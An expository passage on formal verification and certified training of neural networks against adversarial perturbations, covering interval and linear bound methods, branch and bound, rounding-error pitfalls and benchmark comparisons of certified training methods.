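The network is robust at x exactly when m* is positive. Computing m* on CIFAR-10 takes nine minimisations, one for each wrong class. The last layer is usually linear, so a verifier can subtract the weights of class i from those of class y and treat the difference as a single output.

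Most of this work concerns networks built from linear layers and the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If we fix which neurons are active, the whole network is linear and a standard linear program finds the minimum. However, 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of active and inactive states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to solve one by one.

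Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example is NP-complete. A proposed example is easy to check, but a fast method that always finds one would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks that encode 3-SAT problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

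The encoding uses 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)) outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 but positive in between, so it can rule out fractional values. An input that makes all these outputs zero exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual networks are manageable. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 of these puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables.

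Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. An incomplete verifier quickly computes a lower bound on m*, but the bound may be too loose to settle the question. Both kinds are meant to be sound, meaning that everything they prove is true.

### Interval bound propagation

A very small network shows what each method loses. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two separate neurons, A and B, which both compute ReLU(x). Its margin is

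m(x) = A − B + 0.25 = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.25.

The neurons always cancel, so the margin is 0.25 everywhere and the network is robust.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls interval bound propagation (IBP) the least expensive incomplete verifier. It gives every neuron an interval with a centre c and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

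c' = W c + b, r' = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the first layer every r is ε, so each r' is ε Σ_i |w_i|, the worst shift of a linear classifier. A ReLU turns the interval from c − r to c + r into the one from ReLU(c − r) to ReLU(c + r). Half the sum of the new ends is the new centre, and half their difference is the new radius.

In the example, x has centre 0 and radius 1. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so each has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The margin has centre 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its lower bound is −0.75. The margin could only be that low if A were 0 and B were 1. This cannot happen because A and B have the same input, but IBP does not keep track of that connection.

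### Linear bounds and optimised slopes

CROWN, a method from 2018, preserves part of the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a neuron's input lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Such a neuron is called unstable. If the input cannot change sign, the neuron is stable and already linear on the interval, so nothing is lost.

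CROWN works backwards from the margin.

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the linear layer before it, and repeat until the bound is a linear function a·x' + d of the pixels.
4. Take the minimum over the ball, which is a·x + d − ε Σ_i |a_i|, as for any linear classifier.

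The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first has to bound every hidden neuron, either the same way or with IBP.

In the example, A has a positive weight and B a negative one, which gives

m(x) ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = (α − 0.5)x − 0.25.

The lowest value for x between −1 and 1 is −0.25 − |α − 0.5|. CROWN sets α to 0 or 1, and both give −0.75, the same as IBP. Linear bounds do better when neurons are stable. If x ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, CROWN would compute x − x + 0.25 = 0.25 exactly, while IBP would still give −0.75.

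Since every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest bound. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent on the bound. In the example, five steps of 0.1 take α from 0 to 0.5, where the bound is −0.25. The search can stop at any time and the bound will still be valid. On real networks, α,β-CROWN optimises the hidden-layer bounds together with the final bound.

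### The convex relaxation barrier

The bound is still negative, and no other choice of lines would improve it. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of one unstable ReLU is a triangle, with the lines 0 and x below and the line u(x − l)/(u − l) above. At x = 0 in the example, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. A can therefore be 0 while B is 0.5, which makes the margin −0.25. This is the lowest value the two triangles allow, so the optimised slope gives the best bound possible when the neurons are treated one at a time.

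An exact formulation shows what the triangle leaves out. For each unstable neuron, one can introduce a switch s that is either 0 or 1 and require its output a to satisfy

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ x − l(1 − s).

These constraints force a = x when s = 1 and a = 0 when s = 0. Complete verifiers such as MIPVerify give them to a mixed-integer solver. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the triangle. The bad point in the example has B's switch at 0.5, halfway between active and inactive.

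Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) brought most relaxation methods into one framework in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) summarise the result as an inherent barrier to tight verification with layer-by-layer relaxations. To overcome this barrier, a verifier must consider several neurons jointly or divide the problem into cases.

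### Branch and bound

If x ≥ 0, both neurons in the example are active and the margin is x − x + 0.25 = 0.25. If x ≤ 0, both output 0 and the margin is again 0.25. The margin is positive in both cases, and together they cover every input, which proves that the network is robust.

Branch and bound applies this idea to larger networks. It first bounds the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is negative, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. It discards every subproblem with a positive bound and splits the rest again. The search ends when no subproblem remains, when it finds an adversarial example or when time runs out. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes each split as turning a large problem into two more manageable ones. In the worst case, however, n unstable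 neurons lead to 2^n subproblems.

The bound for each subproblem has to make use of the split. Suppose the verifier splits only neuron A and keeps the old lines for B. In the active case,

m(x) ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = x/2 − 0.25.

Over the full range, the function 0.5x − 0.25 falls to −0.75 at x = −1, which the case x ≥ 0 excludes. β-CROWN corrects this by subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0. The subtraction cannot raise the function where x ≥ 0, so the bound remains valid. The function becomes (0.5 − β)x − 0.25, and β = 0.5 raises its minimum to −0.25. Splitting B as well then raises the bound to 0.25 in every case.

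α,β-CROWN optimises both sets of numbers by gradient ascent and runs the bound computations on a GPU. It also adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that tie several neurons together and so exclude points that the separate triangles allow. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note, leading verifiers now combine the two approaches in this way, with convex relaxations to speed up a complete search.

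Some verifiers split the input range instead of the neurons. This works well for a network with five inputs, but halving the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values once would create 2^3072 boxes.

### How much splitting gains on real networks

The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits a neuron. The table compares how many properties SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each proved.

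| Task | Without splitting | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 21 | 25 |
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 161 | 418 |
| Networks rewritten to be harder (ReluSplitter) | 28 | 96 |
| Image classifiers from certified training | 0 | 27 |

The gap ranges from almost zero to the largest possible. SuperSimple had no GPU, so time limits may explain part of the gap on the larger networks. The images in the last row were also chosen to include many difficult ones.

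ReluSplitter, which is close to the worked example, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The true margins stay the same, but they become harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network computes its answer as well as on how robust it is.

Jia and Rinard compared CROWN with MIPVerify on a small digit network trained for both robustness and easy verification. They took 32 test images on which MIPVerify had proved robustness at radius 0.1, and CROWN by itself could prove 29 of them. They then darkened each image until the network was only barely robust according to MIPVerify. CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the darkened images, so even a fairly tight relaxation can fail when the true margin is close to zero.

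### Running times and network sizes

The competition gives every tool the same budget for cloud hardware. α,β-CROWN ran on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory and found a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems. Its results on five tasks show how the difficulty varies.

| Task | Weights | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
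| CIFAR-10 vision transformers at 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The original work on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished, whereas α,β-CROWN now often takes about two seconds. The largest network in the table was not the hardest to verify, partly because some of its tests change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer and residual-network tasks also exclude images that a plain CROWN-type method could verify, so their rates understate performance on ordinary test images.

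Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Two researchers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

Measuring certified accuracy on a full test set takes far more computation. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of images for a seven-layer network and ran out of time on 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. The wider network's timeouts alone would take more than 16 days if run one after another. The true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

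The same verifier timed out on only about 1.3% of images for either network at a radius of 8/255, so a larger radius does not always make verification harder. According to De Palma, networks from ordinary adversarial training are still hard to certify, even though the algorithms have steadily improved.

### Wrong proofs

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computed it has a bug. In the competition, organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may reflect a real advance or a bug. The designers of the problems had removed most images with adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other tasks as incorrect.

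The SoundnessBench task addresses this issue by using networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave eight.

A more general safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each fork is a split, and each end point has a list of numbers that can be used to check that its linear constraints contradict each other. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checker confirms the required equations and inequalities in exact fractions to avoid rounding. The drawback is that the number of splits, and so the length of the proof, can be exponential in the number of neurons,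 according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

### Rounding errors

Even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, because the proof usually assumes real-number arithmetic while the network rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. Reordering the 32-bit calculation as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 also gives 1.

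Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find adversarial examples for images that MIPVerify had declared safe. They darkened each image until it was barely robust, then used the verifier to find a point in the ball with nearly the smallest margin. They added random changes of about 2 × 10^−7 to that point until rounding changed the prediction. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 25 of the 32 images with a fast convolution method and on six with another method on the same GPU. The images were deliberately placed at the edge of robustness, so these rates do not apply to certificates in general.

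An attacker who also supplies the network can do much more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum like the one above and flips the predictions if the result shows that the computer used a particular precision or order of addition. One such network was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, was 0.11% accurate when it received one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten at a time, because the batch size changed the order of addition.

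Researchers tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on four backdoored networks, and each verifier missed at least two of the backdoors. One of the backdoors that every verifier missed never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, although performing the additions in a different order would trigger it.

### Remedies for rounding

Jia and Rinard argue that a safety margin, such as proving robustness at radius 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999, doesn't solve the problem of rounding errors, because nothing limits how far rounding can shift the result. A network's designer can multiply its outputs by 10^7, which increases the rounding errors too.

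Exact arithmetic with fractions would make the verifier's own calculation correct, but it would probably be very slow. The proof would also apply only if the deployed network used exact arithmetic too, which standard deep-learning libraries do not offer.

Directed rounding is more practical: the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the true value. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic also covers the deployed network's output if it uses the same precision and fixed order of operations as the network. Many GPU programs change the order from run to run, and bounds computed in one order are then no longer guaranteed to contain outputs computed in another. Sorting the numbers by size does not solve this, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A sound certificate therefore has to specify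 the hardware and software settings for which it holds.

The remaining option is to change the network so that rounding errors can be corrected. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the computer can round each result back to the correct multiple. The deployed network then computes exactly what the verifier analysed. Verification is already sound and complete for binarised networks, an extreme form in which values are only +1 or −1. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for these networks than for ordinary ones.

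## Training networks that can be certified

*CTBENCH* measured a certified accuracy of about 0% for PGD-trained networks, but on only ten images. De Palma gave a verifier up to 600 seconds for each of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images. At 8/255, the verifier certified none of them for a PGD-trained network, but 35.8% for a network of the same design whose training also used computed bounds.

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified (500 images) |
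|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | PGD and bounds (CC-Dist) | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | PGD and bounds (CC-Dist) | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

Certified training uses part of a verifier during training, so that the network learns weights for which the verifier's bounds are tight. This matters less at very small radii. On Tiny-ImageNet at a radius of 1/255, the verifier certified 17.4% of images for the PGD-trained network and 32.6% for the one trained with certified training.

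### Training on an upper bound of the loss

PGD training lowers the loss at the worst point that an attack finds, and this loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained on an upper bound instead. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences m_i = z_y − z_i between the true logit and the others:

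L = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−m_i)).

The loss falls as any m_i rises. If a verifier proves that m_i is at least b_i everywhere in the ball, then the loss anywhere in the ball is at most

log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−b_i)).

Suppose an attack lowers all nine differences to 3, which gives a loss of 0.37, but the verifier can only prove that they stay above 1, which gives an upper limit of 1.46. The worst-case loss lies between the two. Training can reduce the 1.46 by making the network more robust or by making its bounds tighter, and both help with certification.

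Wong and Kolter took b_i from the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. Solving a linear program for every image and class would be too slow, so they used the dual problem and fixed the slope of each unstable neuron's lower line at u/(u − l). In the two-neuron example of the previous section, this slope is 0.5, which happens to be the best choice. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network then gives the bound, which can be differentiated during training like any other loss.

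The slowest step is finding the limits l and u for the hidden neurons, which takes a pass for every input coordinate and every unstable neuron. Training a small digit network took five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. At radius 0.1, the network had a clean error of 1.80%, an error under PGD of 4.11%, and a proven upper limit of 5.82% on its error under any attack. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had a clean error of 1.07% and an error under PGD of 81.68%.

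Wong and Kolter also used the bound to detect attacks on a deployed network, where the true label is unknown. The system flags an input if it cannot prove that the prediction is the same throughout the ball around that input. If an attacker has changed the network's answer with a perturbation within the radius, the original image lies in that ball and gets a different answer, so the proof must fail. The system therefore never misses such an attack, but it also flags some harmless images.

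### Interval bounds and a growing radius

When Wong and colleagues extended this approach to CIFAR-10, they certified 21.8% of test images at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues raised this to 32.04% with IBP, whose bounds are much cruder but take only about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small digit-classification network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD and two minutes with the method of Wong and colleagues.

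Their training loss is

κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · L(bounds),

where L(bounds) is the upper bound on the worst-case loss, with each b_i computed by IBP. They found that subtracting the logits before bounding them gives a small but consistent improvement. For example, let a hidden neuron h lie between 0 and 1, with z_y = 2h + 0.5 and z_i = h. Bounding the logits separately gives a difference of at least 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Subtracting first gives h + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.

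Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and a radius of zero. The radius then grows slowly to its target or slightly beyond, while κ falls to 1/2. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase in the radius necessary, and a rough calculation shows why. A common way to initialise a layer with 512 inputs gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.06. The absolute weights of one neuron then sum to about 25, so the layer makes every interval about 25 times wider, and the ReLU roughly halves that width. Six such layers would widen the intervals about four million times. At the full radius, the loss would at first come almost entirely from the looseness of these bounds.

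By the end of training at 8/255, the network has adapted to the IBP bound. IBP alone certified 31.56% of test images, and an exact solver with a limit of ten minutes per image raised this by only half a percentage point. Clean accuracy was just 49.49%. At 2/255, IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%, both below the 53.9% that Wong and colleagues had reached with their tighter bounds.

A network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) adapts to interval bounds in particular. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network with IBP at 8/255. They certified 26.66% of images with IBP but only 17.32% with CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds.

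### Making the start of training more stable

Zhang and colleagues found that training on IBP bounds alone often diverged, because the bounds are so loose at first. Their method, CROWN-IBP, bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and the final logit differences with a CROWN backward pass. It then mixes the result with the plain IBP bound:

b_i = (1 − β) · b_i(IBP) + β · b_i(CROWN-IBP).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. Training can therefore begin with β = 1, when IBP is at its loosest, and move towards β = 0 as the radius grows. CROWN-IBP certified 33.06% of images at 8/255. At 2/255 it certified 53.97%, almost ten percentage points more than IBP when neither method used an exact solver. The backward pass needs more computation as the number of classes grows, which is a drawback on larger datasets.

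In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) draw the initial weights from a distribution narrow enough to stop the intervals from widening at each layer. In the rough calculation above, this would mean a standard deviation of about 0.005 instead of 0.06. They also normalise the activations after each layer, and while the radius grows they add penalties for wide intervals and for an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. IBP training had previously needed hundreds of epochs to raise the radius, whereas later CIFAR-10 work with these techniques typically uses 80. Plain IBP training with these changes certified 34.97% of images at 8/255, with 48.94% clean accuracy.

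### Bounding a small box around an attacked image

All these methods train on a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, and at 8/255 they leave clean accuracy below 50%. Newer methods use a training loss that may be lower than the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because a separate verifier provides the proof after training. Branch and bound can also prove robustness when interval bounds alone can't, so the intervals only have to be tight enough for the verifier to complete the proof.

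*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds for only part of the ball. A chosen fraction λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of that part.

1. Use PGD to find an attacked image x_adv in the ball around x.
2. Move x_adv to the nearest point within (1 − λ)ε of x.
3. Run IBP on the box of radius λε around this point.
4. Train on the resulting upper bound of the loss in that box.

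Suppose a colour value is 0.50, the radius is 0.03 and λ is 0.1. If the attack raises the value to 0.53, step 2 moves it back to 0.527 so that the box, which runs from 0.524 to 0.530, stays inside the ball. The intervals entering the network are a tenth as wide as in IBP training, so they accumulate much less error, but they still surround a point where the network is likely to fail.

SABR becomes adversarial training when λ = 0, because the box is then a single point, and IBP training when λ = 1. De Palma used λ = 0.01 for perturbations of 2/255 and 0.7 for 8/255. On a single GPU, training took Müller and colleagues about seven hours on CIFAR-10 and two and a half days on Tiny-ImageNet.

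Melis and colleagues describe TAPS, which splits the network into two parts. IBP carries the full ball through the early layers to compute a box containing all the hidden values the ball can produce. PGD then searches this box for the values that most increase the loss of the remaining layers. The box also contains combinations of values that no permitted image can produce, which raises the estimated loss, but PGD may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the estimate and partly cancels the first error. STAPS does the same but starts from a small SABR box instead of the full ball.

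### One weight between attack and bound

*CTBENCH* and later comparisons often use an even simpler mixture. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), an earlier paper by De Palma and others, proposes taking a weighted average of the attack and the bound. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

(1 − α) · L(attacked image) + α · L(bounds).

CC-IBP averages the logit differences first and then computes a single loss from

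(1 − α) · m_i(x_adv) + α · b_i.

A two-class example shows the effect of α. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the other by 2 on the attacked image, but IBP can only prove that the difference stays above −4.

| α | CC-IBP loss | MTL-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 4.02 | 4.02 |

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP both reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to pure IBP training at α = 1. In between, each loss rises continuously with α. The paper calls a loss with these properties expressive. SABR's loss is also expressive, with λ in place of α. At the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is convex.

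The best weight on the IBP bound is often very small. De Palma used α = 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.004 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, but 0.5 for both at 8/255. Even 0.004 can have a large effect, because a loose bound can produce a loss hundreds of times the loss on the attacked image. On Tiny-ImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered the weight step by step in another method that mixes an attack with IBP. As the weight fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply once the network's bounds had become too loose for the verifier.

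The attack used in these losses can take little compute. At a radius of 8/255, De Palma used one gradient-sign step of ten times the radius from a random start, then clipped the result to the ball, which moves almost every colour value to the edge. In pure FGSM training, a step of only twice the radius led to catastrophic overfitting. De Palma's loss probably avoids this because its bound also penalises high losses inside the ball. At 2/255, De Palma used eight PGD steps within a ball of 2.1 times the radius.

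### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The PGD-trained network at the start of this section has useful qualities that its certifiable counterpart lacks, especially higher clean accuracy. De Palma used it as a teacher. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's internal values or outputs as well as the labels. Here both networks have the same architecture, and the student learns to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer.

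The student's features should stay close to the teacher's under any permitted change to the image. Computing the largest possible distance is as hard as verification, so the method, CC-Dist, approximates it in the same way as CC-IBP approximates the loss. For each feature, let t be the teacher's value on the clean image, h the student's value on the attacked image, and [p, q] the student's IBP interval. CC-Dist shrinks the interval towards h,

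p' = (1 − α)h + αp, q' = (1 − α)h + αq,

and penalises the larger of (p' − t)² and (q' − t)². Take t = 2, h = 1.5 and an interval from 0.5 to 5.5. At α = 0 the penalty is 0.25, which concerns only the attacked image. At α = 0.5 the interval shrinks to between 1 and 3.5 and the penalty is 2.25. At α = 1 the full interval counts and the penalty is 12.25. CC-Dist adds these penalties over all features, multiplies the sum by a small constant and adds it to the CC-IBP loss.

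CC-Dist needs an adversarially trained teacher, since teachers trained without attacks gave worse results. With such a teacher, it improved on CC-IBP at 2/255 by 1.8 points in clean accuracy, 1.6 in accuracy under AutoAttack and 0.9 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it improved clean accuracy by about one point, but the changes in the other two measures were within the variation between runs.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher only in the part of the MTL-IBP loss that doesn't involve the bounds. It replaces the loss on the attacked image with the KL divergence between the teacher's class probabilities on the clean image and the student's on the attacked one. This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.7 to the true class and 0.1 to another, the student's logits for the two should differ by log 7, or about 1.95. The usual cross-entropy loss can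 always be reduced further by making the difference larger.

The table gives results on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The first four rows are De Palma's averages over four or six training runs.

| Method | Radius 2/255: clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Radius 8/255: clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.38% | 68.25% | 63.54% | 52.34% | 36.03% | 35.16% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 68.71% | 63.21% | 54.22% | 36.09% | 35.06% |
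| CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy differ by no more than about 1.5 points for every method, so further progress has to come from training. At 2/255, the gap is 3 to 6 points, representing inputs that AutoAttack fails to break and the verifier fails to certify.

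AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at both radii, but its lead is uncertain. At 8/255, it is less than a point ahead of CC-Dist, whose certified accuracy varied by about half a point between runs. At 2/255, the size of the lead depends heavily on who trained CC-Dist. When Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and code, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure, while AD-CERT reached 65.20%. They acknowledge that a better-tuned teacher might close part of this gap.

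### How much better tuning gains

Mao and colleagues built *CTBENCH* to make such comparisons fairer. They implemented the main methods in one library and searched a grid of settings for each, with up to 250 training runs per benchmark. Most methods improved. Plain IBP, for example, rose from 52.85% to 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, most methods reached nearly the same certified accuracy.

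Kaulen and colleagues object that *CTBENCH* tuned methods for certified accuracy alone, often at the expense of clean accuracy. Every method can trade one kind of accuracy for the other, so a single result per method can be misleading. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other. A network with 80% clean and 64% certified accuracy and one with 77% and 65% can both be on the front, but one with 76% and 63% cannot.

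They searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings. Each method got 300 training runs per benchmark. They used fast incomplete verifiers to guide the search, then ran α,β-CROWN on the best networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares the *CTBENCH* results on CIFAR-10 with a similar or better point from the new fronts.

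| Method | Radius | *CTBENCH*: clean | Certified | New front: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
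| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy at 2/255. Much of the improvement in the older methods came from the clean-image term with weight κ, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. Longer initial phases of ordinary training also helped, as did training at a larger radius than the test radius.

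Better tuning can improve results as much as a new method. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, retuned MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 40.06% and 28.19% for AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one setting of SABR reached 81.96% and 64.11%, about the same as CC-Dist but without a teacher. Distillation might still improve the retuned methods, since neither De Palma nor Melis and colleagues searched settings this widely.

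At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP remain clearly ahead of the older methods. SABR does better when clean accuracy is the priority, and MTL-IBP has slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. The historical figures support this conclusion. Certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 32.04% with IBP in 2018 to only 35.84% with AD-CERT in 2026, and IBP itself reaches 35.35% when retuned. Over the same period, the best result for these methods at 2/255 rose by more than 11 points. SortNet, which uses a different architecture, reaches 40.39% at 8/255.

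These comparisons take a lot of computation. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 front took 1,311 hours. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours without changing the front. Kaulen and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of spending ever more time on the last few images.

### Tuning on the test set

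Researchers commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. De Palma did this to keep the results comparable with earlier work, as did Kaulen and colleagues in their main study. To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test images only for the final measurement.

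The new fronts were worse than the old ones throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published results substantially overstate how well certified training works on new images. But if the networks learned from only the remaining 40,000 images, the smaller training set would account for some of the drop in accuracy.

Choosing the best of many single runs also inflates results. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their Pareto fronts with three random seeds, some settings were worse than others on both measures, so they had been on the fronts only because of a lucky run. The standard deviation between seeds was as high as half a percentage point, which is at least as large as most of the differences in certified accuracy between recent methods at 8/255.

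## Why looser bounds train better networks

The leading certified networks in the last section were all trained with interval bounds, which are the loosest common bounds on an ordinary network. Kaulen and colleagues still called this surprising in 2026 because a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss that training is meant to reduce.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured the effect. They took an ordinarily trained digit classifier, plotted the share of images each relaxation could certify as the perturbation radius grew, and used the area under the curve as a score for tightness. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each one with the relaxation used to train it.

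| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, digits at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong–Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox treats stable neurons exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ones. CROWN-IBP here means the pure version, which never switches to plain IBP during training.

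Training and certifying with the same relaxation makes sense because networks adapt to the bounds they train on, as the last section showed for IBP. For example, IBP certified none of the images at radius 0.3 for fully connected digit classifiers trained with CROWN or the Wong–Kolter relaxation.

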